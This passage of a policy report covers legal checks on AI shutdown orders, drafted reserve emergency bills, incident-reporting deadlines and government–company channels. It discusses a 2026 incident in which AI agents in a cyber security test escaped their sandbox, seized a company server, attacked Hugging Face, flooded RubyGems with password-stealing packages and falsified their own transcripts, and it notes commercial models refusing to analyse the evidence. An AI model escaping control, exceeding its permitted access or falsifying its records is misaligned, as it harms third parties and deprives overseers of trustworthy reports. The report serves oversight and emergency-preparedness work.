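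The bill's most serious omission is an end date for orders. In the text that the US House of Representatives published, an order lasts until the secretary lifts it or a court overturns it. If a developer fixes the flaw on day 70, both appeal deadlines will have passed, and the bill gives the company no way to argue that the danger is over. Unlike the Defense Production Act, the bill also doesn't protect a company from customers who sue because it obeyed an order.

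Sobel's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* does better on publicity, and lets a data centre reopen once it has reported the incident and taken steps to prevent another. But the right to apply to the High Court arises only when officials themselves close premises or switch off systems because they suspect that an operator has broken the rules or is about to. An operator that obeyed a mistaken order would have a weaker remedy than one suspected of breaking the rules, because it would have to seek ordinary judicial review, which rarely leads to compensation.

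California's legislators still have to decide who would review a shutdown order and how long it could last.

### A model clause

The clause below assumes that the law already defines the danger that justifies an order.

1. An order must state the danger, the evidence and why a milder measure would not be enough. The government must publish it within 24 hours, leaving out only details that would help an attacker.
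2. The order ends after 48 hours unless an independent technical body confirms in writing that the evidence supports it.
3. The government must bring the order before a judge within 72 hours. The judge hears the company and weighs the evidence without presuming that the government is right. If the judge has not approved the order within seven days of its issue, it ends.
4. An approved order ends 14 days after its issue. A judge may extend it for up to 30 days at a time on up-to-date evidence, but only a new law can keep it in force beyond 90 days. Officials may not issue another order on the same facts.
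5. The company, or anyone whose safety depends on the model, may ask the judge at any time to end or change the order.
6. Officials may not use an order to punish lawful opinions, win a contract dispute or favour a competitor.
7. If officials lacked reasonable evidence when they issued the order, the government pays the company's direct losses. Customers may not sue a company for obeying.
8. These limits apply to any order that stops or restricts an AI model because it is dangerous, whatever law officials use. If a court strikes down one of the limits, the power to issue orders under this law ends too.

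The last sentence is a response to *Chadha*, so that the power can't outlive its checks. The periods are judgments, not findings, and several of the choices are open to dispute:

| Choice | Model clause | How the other side would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| When a judge becomes involved | Within days of the order | Before the order, to prevent harm; or only if the company sues, to save officials' time |
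| What happens if nobody rules in time | The order ends | The order stands, as in the AI Kill Switch Act |
| Who extends an order | A judge, then Congress after 90 days | Congress from the start, as Braver and Somin want for national emergencies |
| How far judges defer | Not at all | Substantially, because officials have secret intelligence and more expertise |
| When the government pays | If the evidence was poor at the time | Never; or whenever the danger proves unreal |
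| Which laws the limits cover | All of them | Only the new power |

The riskiest choice is to let an order lapse if the judge is slow to rule, because a reckless developer could then legally restart a dangerous model. A legislator who worries about this more than about abuse of the power could keep the order in force until the judge rules and require daily hearings after the seventh day.

Extending the limits to other laws will probably meet the most resistance from national security officials, who would have to defend some export controls before a judge within days. The clause would have helped users of Fable 5 only with that extension, which would have required the government to obtain a technical finding by 14 June and a judge's approval by 19 June to keep the model offline. Instead, the government kept it offline for several weeks based only on its own assertions.

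## Keeping a drafted emergency bill in reserve

A legislature that doubts whether such checks will hold can keep a bill in reserve instead of enacting the power. The Reagan administration did this with Nixon's price controls, after the law behind them had expired in 1974. By July 1983 officials had written a simplified version of the law to send to Congress in a national emergency, according to papers in the Reagan Library's *WHORM Subject File Code* (2026). It was one of 11 draft bills in a package that also covered credit, foreign trade and emergency taxes. Reagan would have needed Congress to pass the bill before he could freeze prices, which Nixon had been able to do with only his own signature.

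### The forms a draft can take

The Reagan drafts stayed inside the government, so nobody outside could object to them. A government can instead publish its draft, as Britain did in 2011 with the Home Office's *Draft Detention of Terrorist Suspects (temporary extension) Bills*, which would have let police hold a terrorist suspect without charge for 28 days instead of 14. The same year it published a draft bill for stricter controls on suspects it could not prosecute. Brokenshire (2011), in *Report on Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures Bill*, explained for the government that Parliament could comment in advance, so that ministers could make changes before they needed the law. The draft bill on stricter controls required stronger evidence than the ordinary regime did, because its measures were harsher.

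Outside experts can write a model law, a text that many legislatures can copy in whole or in part. This suits a federal country, where dozens of states may want similar powers.

Presidential emergency action documents are executive orders, proclamations and messages to Congress that officials write in advance for a president to sign. They resemble reserve bills, except that most don't need a vote in Congress to take effect. Officials wrote the first ones under President Eisenhower, in case of a nuclear attack. The Brennan Center reports that 56 were in effect in 2017. All are secret, none has leaked, and no law requires the president to show them to a congressional committee. Papers about past versions mention censoring the news and suspending habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court.

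At least one of these documents concerns section 706 of the Communications Act, the wartime power over wired networks. The George W. Bush administration seems to have added three more such documents, according to the Brennan Center's *New Documents Illuminate the President’s Secret, Unchecked Emergency Powers* (2022). A draft order to disconnect networks during a foreign AI attack may therefore already exist. Such a document cannot give the president new lawful power, but a court could rule on this only after the president had signed it. Pre-written orders are much safer when a committee has read them and they apply a power that Congress has granted.

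### What happened to earlier drafts

In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a blog post for people who want to influence AI policy, gabsherm argues that crisis laws consist almost entirely of proposals that somebody had already written. History supports this for the content of crisis laws, but less so for how quickly they pass.

During the First World War the British government made emergency rules piecemeal and often lost when people challenged them in court. In 1924 officials began studying the powers they would need in another war, and by July 1937 they had a draft Defence Bill and a full code of regulations to go with it. On 22 August 1939 the Cabinet decided to introduce the bill, and it became law two days later. The War Book, the government's manual for going to war, also included plans for a bill to create wartime ministries. Parliament passed that bill in a single day, on 1 September.

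The preparation ensured that the government never lacked legal powers during the war. But planners had marked the home secretary's power to detain people on suspicion for a final review by ministers, and nobody found time for it in the rush of August. The government later detained more than a thousand people without trial. *Organisation at the Centre*, a chapter of the British official history of the war, adds that where planning was incomplete, as it was for industry, the government preferred claiming too much power to claiming too little. Parliament did most of its scrutiny afterwards, when MPs attacked several regulations and got some changed.

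The Coronavirus Act 2020 grew out of a draft bill for pandemic influenza. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Pandemic Influenza (Emergency) Bill* (2020), dated 21 January, had 22 clauses on matters such as registering extra nurses, recording deaths and closing schools. Officials thought COVID-19 needed broadly the same legislation as influenza, according to a paper released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). The government introduced the new bill on 19 March, and it became law on 25 March.

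The old draft supplied only part of the UK Parliament's *Coronavirus Bill*, which had more than 75 clauses. The UK Parliament's *Coronavirus Bill Explanatory Notes* (2020) list powers over gatherings and potentially infectious people that the January draft lacked. Another addition came from Operation Yellowhammer, the contingency plan for leaving the EU without a deal. Hammond and Sweeney (2020), in *Covid-19*, told ministers on 9 March that the environment department wanted powers, which officials had written for that plan, to demand data from food companies.

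Both the old and the new clauses caused problems. The influenza draft contained a plan to relax the safeguards on detaining mental health patients. Officials noted its human rights implications but kept it. The government abandoned the plan for England in December 2020 without using it. The clause on infectious people was a late addition. In May 2020 the Crown Prosecution Service reviewed the first 44 charges under the Act and found all of them wrong, because there was no evidence that the people charged might be infectious.

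MPs passed every stage of the bill in one day, although they secured a vote every six months on whether to keep the powers. The bill also needed Wales's consent, but Assembly committees did not examine it in the usual way, according to the Senedd (2020).

The government took its most urgent measures under an existing law. On 10 February, 44 days before the reserve bill became law, it made coronavirus regulations under a public health act of 1984 (House of Commons Library, 2020). It also used the 1984 act to impose England's lockdown in March, and MPs did not vote on the lockdown until May. The dormant power took effect sooner than the reserve bill and restricted people's lives far more, with less scrutiny beforehand.

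**The model health law of 2001.** Lawyers at Georgetown and Johns Hopkins universities released the first draft of the Model State Emergency Health Powers Act in October 2001, while anthrax letters were still killing Americans. The act would let officials quarantine people and take over hospitals in an emergency. By mid-2006, the drafters counted 38 states that had passed provisions taken from it or closely related to it. That definition is loose, so the count is a poor guide to how many states adopted the text itself. Civil liberties groups had time to attack the quarantine powers before most states voted. But the states passed these laws in preparation for the next emergency, so the model act was mainly a source of dormant powers rather than a bill held in reserve.

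In April 2008 US Treasury officials wrote a memo, "Break the Glass", on rescuing banks by buying their bad mortgage assets or putting capital into them. A shorter, three-page bill followed on 20 September, five days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. It would have let the Treasury spend $700 billion and barred courts from reviewing how it did so. gabsherm says the 2008 bank rescue grew from a three-page proposal drafted months earlier, which seems to merge the two documents.

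The House voted down a revised version of the bill on 29 September. The law passed on 3 October was much longer, allowed court review and created oversight bodies. Less than two weeks later, the Treasury announced that it would buy shares in banks, although it had asked for the money to buy bad assets. It was right to keep both options open in the April memo.

In December 2020 the public learned that Russian spies had entered US government networks through updates to SolarWinds software. Nine months earlier, a commission set up by Congress had published more than 80 recommendations on cyber security. Congress drew on them for a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, but did not pass it until March 2022. The law left the details to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which missed its October 2025 deadline for final rules. An emergency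 bill that leaves hard definitions for later can therefore fail to work even after it passes.

| Law | What existed before the crisis | Time to enactment |
|---|---|---|
| British defence powers, 1939 | A full bill and regulations | 2 days from the Cabinet's decision |
| Coronavirus Act, 2020 | Part of a bill | 2 weeks from the declaration of a pandemic |
| State health powers laws, after 2001 | No model act until the anthrax attacks | Months to several years |
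| US bank rescue, 2008 | A policy memo | 18 days from Lehman's failure |
| US cyber incident reporting, 2022 | Published recommendations | 15 months from disclosure of the hack |

Having a draft ready does not explain these differences. Congress acted on the banks within 18 days because it feared an economic collapse, and nothing comparable forced it to act after SolarWinds. Reagan's officials also expected delays. In an options paper held by the Reagan Library, they noted that the 1968 income tax surcharge had taken more than 18 months to pass Congress. Drafting a law early probably does more to improve it than to speed its passage.

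### When the legislature cannot act

A committee of both Houses of Parliament examined Britain's draft bills on pre-charge detention and called them unsatisfactory and unreliable, according to the UK Parliament's *Committee publishes report on pre-charge detention* (2011). Ministers would need the bills after police had arrested someone, and they could hardly explain the case to Parliament without prejudicing the trial. Parliament might also pass the law too late if it were in recess, and it could not pass the law at all during an election campaign because it would be dissolved.

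The committee wanted ministers to have a limited power to extend detention by order. In Parallel Parliament's *Protection of Freedoms Bill Debate* (2012), the committee's chairman, Lord Armstrong, gave the example of a suspect who had already spent ten days in custody with a weekend coming up. The government replied that emergency legislation would keep extensions exceptional. It agreed to such a power only for the period between Parliament's dissolution and the start of the next session, when the home secretary can now make an urgent order lasting three months. At all other times Britain still relies on the reserve bill.

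An AI emergency would raise similar problems. Ministers might be unable to describe a model's flaw to legislators without helping others exploit it. The emergency could also come when Parliament is in recess. OpenAI disclosed the July attack on 21 July, about when Parliament usually leaves for the summer.

### Reserve bill or enacted power?

The invented figures in the hedge calculation (a yearly benefit of $500 million against $250 million of misuse) can help compare the two. Let *r* be the share of that benefit that a reserve bill would still deliver, after allowing for delay and for the chance that it does not pass. Nobody can misuse the bill before it passes, so it is the better choice if it delivers more than the enacted power's net gain of $250 million:

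*r* × $500 million > $250 million

The reserve bill is better only if *r* is above 50%. If the bill had an 80% chance of passing, and 60% of the avoidable harm still lay ahead when it did, *r* would be 48% and the enacted power would be slightly better. But if officials could already improvise with other laws, and the new power only added to them, the enacted power would lose $50 million a year. Any reserve bill with a chance of helping would then be better. The comparison leaves out misuse after the bill passes, which a short sunset clause can limit.

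The value of *r* depends on the emergency. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's source code in about 44 hours, less time than Britain needed to pass its 1939 bill, even with a text ready and war approaching. For an attack that fast, *r* is close to zero, but it could be close to 100% if criminals were using a stolen model over several months.

A legislature could therefore enact a narrow power to pause a model for a few days and keep longer or harsher measures, such as closing data centres, in a reserve bill. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, likewise recommends both drafts prepared in advance and contingency powers with predefined triggers.

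The main democratic argument for a reserve bill is that legislators vote on it when they know the facts of the crisis. Drafters can undermine this by writing factual findings into the bill in advance. In January 1984, with no legislator there to object, Reagan's officials proposed giving the president more freedom under an even broader reserve bill, the Defense Resources Act, which dated from 1972. The president would no longer have had to make a specific finding about inflation, because the bill declared on Congress's behalf that "immediate steps must be taken". Other changes would have let the president ration goods without freezing prices, and control prices without controlling wages.

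A crisis can also revive proposals that legislators had resisted. Surveillance proposals that had lacked political support became the core of the Patriot Act within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, gabsherm notes.

### How to prepare and maintain a draft

1. **Find the gaps first.** Reagan's working group surveyed existing emergency law in December 1982, seven months before it finished its draft bills, according to the Reagan Library. British departments in 2020 had to confirm that each clause was necessary to prevent significant harm and that only a new Act could provide it. An AI bill should meet the same test.
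2. **Share the drafting.** The ministry responsible should work with legislative lawyers from the main parties and the government's AI testing body. The US Senate (1976) complained that Congress had let the executive draft emergency laws and, in large measure, make them.
3. **Publish the text and hold a hearing.** AI companies, hospitals and civil liberties groups should all see it. Only details that would help an attacker need to stay secret.
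4. **Write the orders as well.** Britain had its regulations ready in 1939, and Reagan's officials drafted executive orders alongside their bills. Without them, a new law may be useless on its first day.
5. **Revise it every year,** and after any election or serious AI incident. Each clause should have a named official who can justify it, and drafters should delete any clause that nobody will defend.
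6. **Agree how to pass it.** Party leaders should settle who can recall the legislature, how much debate the bill will get and when members will vote again on keeping it.

The drafters must also decide what to leave blank. Reagan's officials left out fines, some prison terms and the rate of an emergency tax. They wrote alternative clauses so that Congress could choose between the existing courts and a new one.

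| Part of an AI bill | What to do in the draft | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Findings about the emergency | Leave blank | Legislators should decide them on the evidence |
| Names of models and companies, start date | Leave blank | Nobody can know them yet |
| Technical thresholds | Fill in and update every year | They go out of date quickly |
| Agency in charge | Write alternatives | Governments reorganise |
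| Danger that justifies an order | Write in full | Officials would define it too broadly in a crisis |
| Court review, end date, compensation and forbidden purposes | Write in full | Legislators in a hurry may leave them out |

Chatham House also advises settling a text's scope and main duties early and leaving disputes over enforcement until governments approve the text. That may help countries negotiate a treaty, but with a domestic bill, legislators would have to resolve the hardest questions about coercion during the emergency, when they have the least time.

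### AI bills that could serve as reserve drafts

The AI Kill Switch Act is the closest thing the US Congress has to a reserve bill for an AI emergency. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, but its sponsors can reintroduce the same text. Congress should add the missing end date and clarify the testing exclusion before a crisis.

California's SB 1047 may be the most thoroughly examined text, since both houses of the state legislature passed it in 2024 before Newsom vetoed it. Its definition of a full shutdown would be a useful starting point for turning the state's November recommendations into a bill. In Britain, Sobel's amendment could supply the clauses on data centres.

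The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act are better suited to the months after a crisis, and Kennedy's bill would give officials no power to use during one.

Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence has little chance of passing now. But it could become the main bill Congress considers after a disaster, so even its opponents have reason to examine its definitions and limits beforehand.

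## Standing channels between governments and AI companies

Reserve bills and standby authorities help only once officials learn that something has gone wrong. On 5 July 2026, OpenAI's staff discovered that agents had taken over Artifactory, the company's package server. The next day, according to OpenAI, they reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. Software companies have reported flaws to one another for decades, so the staff knew what to send and where. No comparable routine existed for telling a government that AI agents had taken over a server.

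### What has to pass in the first hours

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists more than a dozen questions that officials would want OpenAI to answer about the July attack. Most of them, such as how hard the sandbox was to escape and what instructions the agents had, can wait for weeks. Officials need to know within hours whether any harm is continuing and whether the company has warned the victims. They also need to know what the company can stop and how long that would take, since OpenAI needed ten days to shut down one family of models.

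The company needs information from the government too. Officials may know from a victim or an intelligence agency that an incident has spread beyond the company when the company still considers it internal. They may know that a hospital relies on the model the company is about to switch off. The company also needs to know which official speaks for the government, or it may get conflicting requests from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and a state attorney general.

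In July, OpenAI had the alerts about its agents and Hugging Face had the attack logs. The law firm Thompson Coburn (2026) notes that the two companies had to combine what they knew to understand the event.

### Why the information fails to arrive

A company may not know whom in government to contact. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the White House's August framework left open how developers should engage the government before releasing a model. Officials presented the final text at a meeting and did not let anyone keep or photograph it, so companies largely rely on their memory of what it says.

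Officials also cannot give classified intelligence to people without a security clearance. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Officials may share the results with developers as appropriate. A developer with no cleared staff on duty might learn that the government considers its model dangerous without learning why.

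Fear of liability is harder to remove. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its agents' cyber attacks, Lost Coast Outpost reports. The suit may be justified, but lawyers at other developers will remember it when someone asks whether to alert the state to an emergency. A prompt report can also give prosecutors evidence that the company knew what its agents were doing.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes some of these obstacles. It covers "cyber threat indicators", such as the flaw an attacker used. A company that shares them under the Act's rules can't be sued for sharing them, the government can't release them under public records law, and competitors can exchange them without breaching antitrust law. But the company remains liable for the attack itself. The Act also fits AI imperfectly, because an account of how AI agents broke into a server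 is probably a threat indicator, but evidence that a model can help design a pathogen probably isn't.

The Act expires on 11 December unless Congress renews it. A month earlier, a federal task force had discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays a Reuters story. If the Act lapses, it would be much harder to get them to report attacks without that fear.

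Even with the Act in force, developers who wanted to jointly suspend a type of agent would still need a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, negotiated before the emergency.

Confidentiality rules encourage companies to report incidents but can also keep the information from other developers who need it. Under California's AI safety law, SB 53, state officials may pass incident reports to other parts of the state government and to federal authorities, but not to other developers exposed to the same failure, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. If one developer reported that agents could escape through a widely used package server, California could not send that report to the developer's competitors. The AI Kill Switch Act would also keep reports confidential, and it doesn't mention warning other developers.

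### The channels that exist

| Channel | What passes through it | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US cyber agency's AI playbook | Voluntary reports of AI security incidents and flaws | Published, but the sharing law it relies on is about to expire |
| AI information sharing and analysis center | Warnings between companies and government | Planned in July 2025; the June 2026 executive order does not mention it |
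| Testing agreements with the US and British institutes | Early access to models, and test results | Britain was testing a new model in October; US access also falls under the unpublished framework |
| Frontier Model Forum | Warnings between developers | Companies have had a sharing agreement since 2025; governments are not part of it |
| Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse | Software flaws and their fixes | Operating since July 2026 |
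| White House AI task force | Discussion of incident reporting | Meeting since October, with no reporting rule adopted by mid-November |

The closest thing to a standing channel for incidents is a playbook that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published in January 2025, after two tabletop exercises with companies and foreign governments. Companies report incidents through the agency's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with industry. According to ExecutiveGov, the reporting checklist includes a description of the incident, how the company detected it, and which AI systems and users it affected. The agency analyses the report and passes it to partners who need it.

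CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) urges partners to share information "early and often", but every step is voluntary. It deals with cyber security, so a developer worried about a model's knowledge of pathogens would need another way to report it. CISA's position is also uncertain, as Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, found that the agency had no visible role in the task force that Trump announced in October to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies. An analysis from the California Legislature describes a state bill for a similar playbook, with a start date of January 2027.

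An industry uses an information sharing and analysis center to pool warnings about threats. Banks have had one since 1999. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the Department of Homeland Security to create one for AI. Eleven months later, Executive Order 14409 gave a Treasury-led clearinghouse the related task of coordinating the search for software flaws.

That clearinghouse is Gold Eagle. CyberScoop reported at the launch that Gold Eagle was already receiving intelligence on flaws and deciding which to fix first. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order published in the Federal Register, limits the clearinghouse to finding and repairing vulnerabilities. The Artifactory flaw would have fallen within that remit, but the order provides no way to report that agents had organised themselves to exploit it.

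A section of Executive Order 14409 is the basis for the August framework on early access to models, and the order rules out using that section to create a compulsory licence. Axios found that the framework has no process for publicly reporting incidents that a model causes before its release.

The testing agreements may be the best foundation for an emergency channel. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in 2024. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025) describes outside evaluators working with OpenAI's engineers to find and fix security flaws in real time. British testers had been examining OpenAI's safeguards since May 2025 under an ongoing programme. Both sides therefore already have specialists who know the models and one another. The agreements are for testing,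 but adding a night-time phone number and an agreed emergency procedure would cost little.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Another developer could learn of a danger quickly this way, but a government would hear of it only if a member chose to pass it on.

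### Reporting deadlines compared

A legal duty to report provides a minimum for companies that would not volunteer.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State emergency office, or law enforcement for the 24-hour report | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | State government | Takes effect in January 2027 |
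| EU AI Act and code of practice | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 5 days for a serious cyber security breach and 2 to 15 days for other incidents | European AI Office | In force, though the code is voluntary |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 15 days | Department of Homeland Security | Bill |
| California expert panel | 48 hours | State government | Recommendation |

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts New York's single deadline with those in California and the EU, which vary with severity. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the 24-hour report goes to law enforcement.

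The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline. California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, and that the fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A company may be unable to tell whether a model's behavior fits the fourth category until it has investigated. Mission Local reports that California said the July incident did not meet the threshold.

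The EU definition is uncertain too. It covers serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects, so the European Commission has issued guidelines that add serious cyber security breaches. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. LawAI notes that OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a library of shared code, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal passwords. OpenAI also filed a report on a German wiki that its agents had taken over in the spring, but the Commission would not say when it received the report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

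Companies may soon have to send several reports about the same emergency. Representative Moran co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, which would send reports to Homeland Security. His own *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), drafted in June, would send them to the Commerce Department. California's SB 53 allows the state to recognise federal reporting rules at least as strict as its own, according to the text on CounselStack. Congress could use this provision to let companies file once, but it would first have to settle on one recipient.

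### Which deadline would have helped in July 2026?

A reporting deadline runs from the moment the company becomes aware of an incident, so the answer depends on which discovery would have counted as becoming aware. The table gives the answer for each of three possible discoveries.

| Discovery | 48 hours | 72 hours | 5 days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June: staff trace an alert to the ExploitGym test | 29 June | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
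| 5 July: staff find that agents control Artifactory | 7 July | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
| 20 July: OpenAI links its agents to Hugging Face | 22 July | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. If either of the first two discoveries had counted, any deadline of five days or less would have produced a report before the break-in began. A 15-day deadline would have produced one during the break-in or a week after it, depending on which discovery counted. If only the link to Hugging Face counted, no deadline would have helped, and even a 48-hour report would have come a day after OpenAI told the public.

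California's proposed 48-hour deadline would therefore have been useful only with a broader definition of a reportable incident. LawAI recommends requiring developers to report whenever a model circumvents their controls, whether or not anyone is harmed. Both early discoveries would probably have qualified. LawAI also recommends requiring developers to maintain reasonable detection procedures, so that they can't avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them.

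A report on 7 July would have informed officials that agents had taken over a server, that OpenAI had rebuilt it and that the tests were resuming that day. An official would still have had to see why this was alarming, which the leaders of OpenAI's own response had not done, and then persuade the company to wait. California's emergency office mainly deals with fires and earthquakes, so it would have needed help from AI specialists.

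Arnold and Llerena think that companies may be able to report events like the Hugging Face breach on a relaxed schedule, with only the most severe incidents requiring a rapid response. A relaxed schedule seems wrong for the first notice, because the agents were still attacking OpenAI's own network on 19 July. Their alternative, in which companies send a simple notice at once and a full account after the danger has passed, suits this case better.

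Hugging Face's report to law enforcement was another chance to alert OpenAI sooner, without any new reporting law. If the report had included the OpenAI server name, an official with a list of emergency contacts could have called OpenAI up to four days before the two companies made the connection themselves.

### Older channels in aviation, banking and cyber security

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a hill near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same hill after a similar misunderstanding about the approach. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had told TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a reporting programme, but pilots hesitated to confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them. In 1976 NASA, which could not punish pilots, took over collecting the reports.

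NASA removes names from the aviation safety reports it receives, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The system has received more than two million reports, so pilots evidently trust it. Its effect on safety is harder to isolate. A joint government and industry team that used safety data to choose improvements credits its work with an 83% fall in the risk of death on US airlines between 1998 and 2008, but aircraft and training also improved.

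LawAI suggests a similar safe harbour for AI developers. It would suit near misses, such as an agent that escapes a sandbox and harms nobody, but would be harder to justify for an attack with victims. Aviation's safe harbour excludes accidents and crimes. Airlines must report a crash to investigators immediately by the fastest means available and can send the written report later.

Since 2022, American banks have had to notify their regulator of a serious computer incident within 36 hours of determining that one has occurred. A phone call or email is enough. Banks' older duty to report suspicious transactions shows the risk of a low threshold. A bank can be punished for failing to report but is protected from lawsuits when it does, so it has reason to report almost anything. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group that wants lighter rules, surveyed 19 banks and found that law enforcement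 followed up on a median of 4% of these reports. A report can be useful without a follow-up, but AI developers with similar incentives could easily overwhelm a small office with reports.

The most direct evidence on voluntary sharing comes from cyber security, and it is mixed. Under the 2015 Act, the government built a system for exchanging threat indicators automatically. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the number shared fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because one important agency had stopped contributing. Direct warnings look more promising because each one gives a particular organisation something to act on. In 2023 the cyber agency sent more than 1,200 warnings to organisations that appeared to be in the early stages of a ransomware attack, though that count doesn't show how many attacks the warnings prevented.

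### What a playbook should contain

The playbook should name a duty officer and a deputy on each side who can be reached at any hour. At least one person at the company should be cleared to receive classified information. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July and the attack on Hugging Face all came at weekends. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that severe warnings reach a person within minutes on any day, according to Thompson Coburn. Each side should call the other's number unannounced every month to check that someone answers.

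**A severity scale.** OpenAI is writing internal rules on which kinds of model behaviour staff must escalate and who may pause a test. An agreed scale would connect such rules to a call outside the company:

| Level | What the company has found | First notice to the government |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A model got past an important control but stayed inside the company | Within 48 hours, in writing |
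| 2 | A model entered outside systems without permission, or someone stole its weights | Within an hour, by phone |
| 3 | People may die or essential services may fail | Immediately, by phone, including to the police |

To avoid repeating the banks' problem, level 1 needs a list of the controls that count, because agents may get past minor ones every day.

**A template for the first message.** It should fit on one page and separate facts from guesses. It should cover:

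- who is reporting and how to reach them for the next 24 hours;
- what happened, when, and whether it is continuing;
- whether the model has reached anyone else's systems;
- what the company has stopped, and what else it could stop within an hour;
- whom it has already told;
- when it will send the next update.

A hypothetical message for 5 July might have read: "Agents in a cyber security test took control of an internal server. We have taken it offline. We are checking whether they reached the internet. We expect to resume tests on 7 July." From the last sentence, an official would have known to ask about the plan to resume tests.

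**Evidence preservation.** The company should save the model weights, activity logs and affected machines before it repairs anything. It should also keep a copy of the logs where its models can't alter them, because some agents in the July incident falsified their own transcripts, according to LawAI. The playbook should name an AI model to analyse the evidence, since commercial models refused to do this for Hugging Face. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* reports that Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a model from a Chinese company. An American agency might be unwilling to do the same.

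Each message between a government and an AI company should carry a label showing how far the recipient may pass it on. Cyber security teams already use a colour code for this, from red (only the named recipients) to clear (anyone). The company's lawyers should settle in advance what a first message may contain, and the duty officer should have written permission to send one without waiting for them. Officials should be able to warn a potential victim immediately, without naming the company that reported the danger.

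The government and the company should each publicly announce only what they have verified, and should give the other an hour's notice. Neither should be able to veto the other's statements. The conflicting accounts of who discovered the July breach show how quickly the public record can become confused.

### Will the companies shape the response?

A government that depends on companies for information may start to see an emergency the way those companies do. Trump postponed signing Executive Order 14409 in May, reportedly after several technology executives objected, and then signed a narrower version, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). Developers also proposed changes to the August framework, which the public has not seen.

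Companies sometimes ask for stricter rules. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing, along with stronger cybersecurity. These measures directly address the July incident. OpenAI could also afford them more easily than a small rival could, and a company that proposes the rules can draw attention to the failures it has already begun to fix.

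Personal relationships create pressure too. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told California senators that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so they can keep working with them. Officials have the same problem when developers give them access to models voluntarily.

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show how much damage this can do. After the first crash, in October 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if left unfixed. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second one crashed in March 2019, bringing the total deaths to 346. The FAA had frequent contact with Boeing but had also delegated much of its safety work to the company's employees.

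One argument for standing channels is that officials who avoid contact with an AI company become more dependent on its version of events, because they hear about an incident from its press release. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the policy institute IAPS, makes this point about the July incident, when policymakers depended on the companies' choices about what to disclose.

A government can limit a company's influence without closing the channel. The officials who take the company's call should not be the ones who decide whether to order a shutdown. They should check its account with victims, independent examiners and whistleblowers. California's panel wants to extend whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees. If the accounts conflict, officials need the power to demand records. After the emergency, they should publish a log of their contacts with the company,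 including any request to delay or soften an order.

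## Writing and testing a government response plan

A company's warning is useful only if the official who receives it knows whom to call and which decisions they can make. The table lists the parts of a response plan in roughly the order officials would need them.

| Part | Choice to make | Usual mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Rely on companies' reports, or also look independently | Starting the plan only when someone declares an emergency |
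| Severity level | Grade the event by the harm done or by how far control has failed | Waiting to learn the harm before setting a level |
| Lead agency | One lead for every AI emergency, or a lead that depends on the type of harm | Naming a committee |
| Decision rights | Which steps a duty officer may take alone | Reserving everything for people who may be asleep |
| Containment | Automatic or deliberate measures, and the test for lifting them | Lifting them as soon as the activity stops |
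| Public communication | Speak early with gaps, or wait for a full account | Presenting the first account as complete |
| Recovery | What to restore first, and who declares it safe | Ignoring the damage done by the response itself |
| Review | Who investigates, and with what powers | Leaving it to the people who ran the response |

### Where the advice comes from

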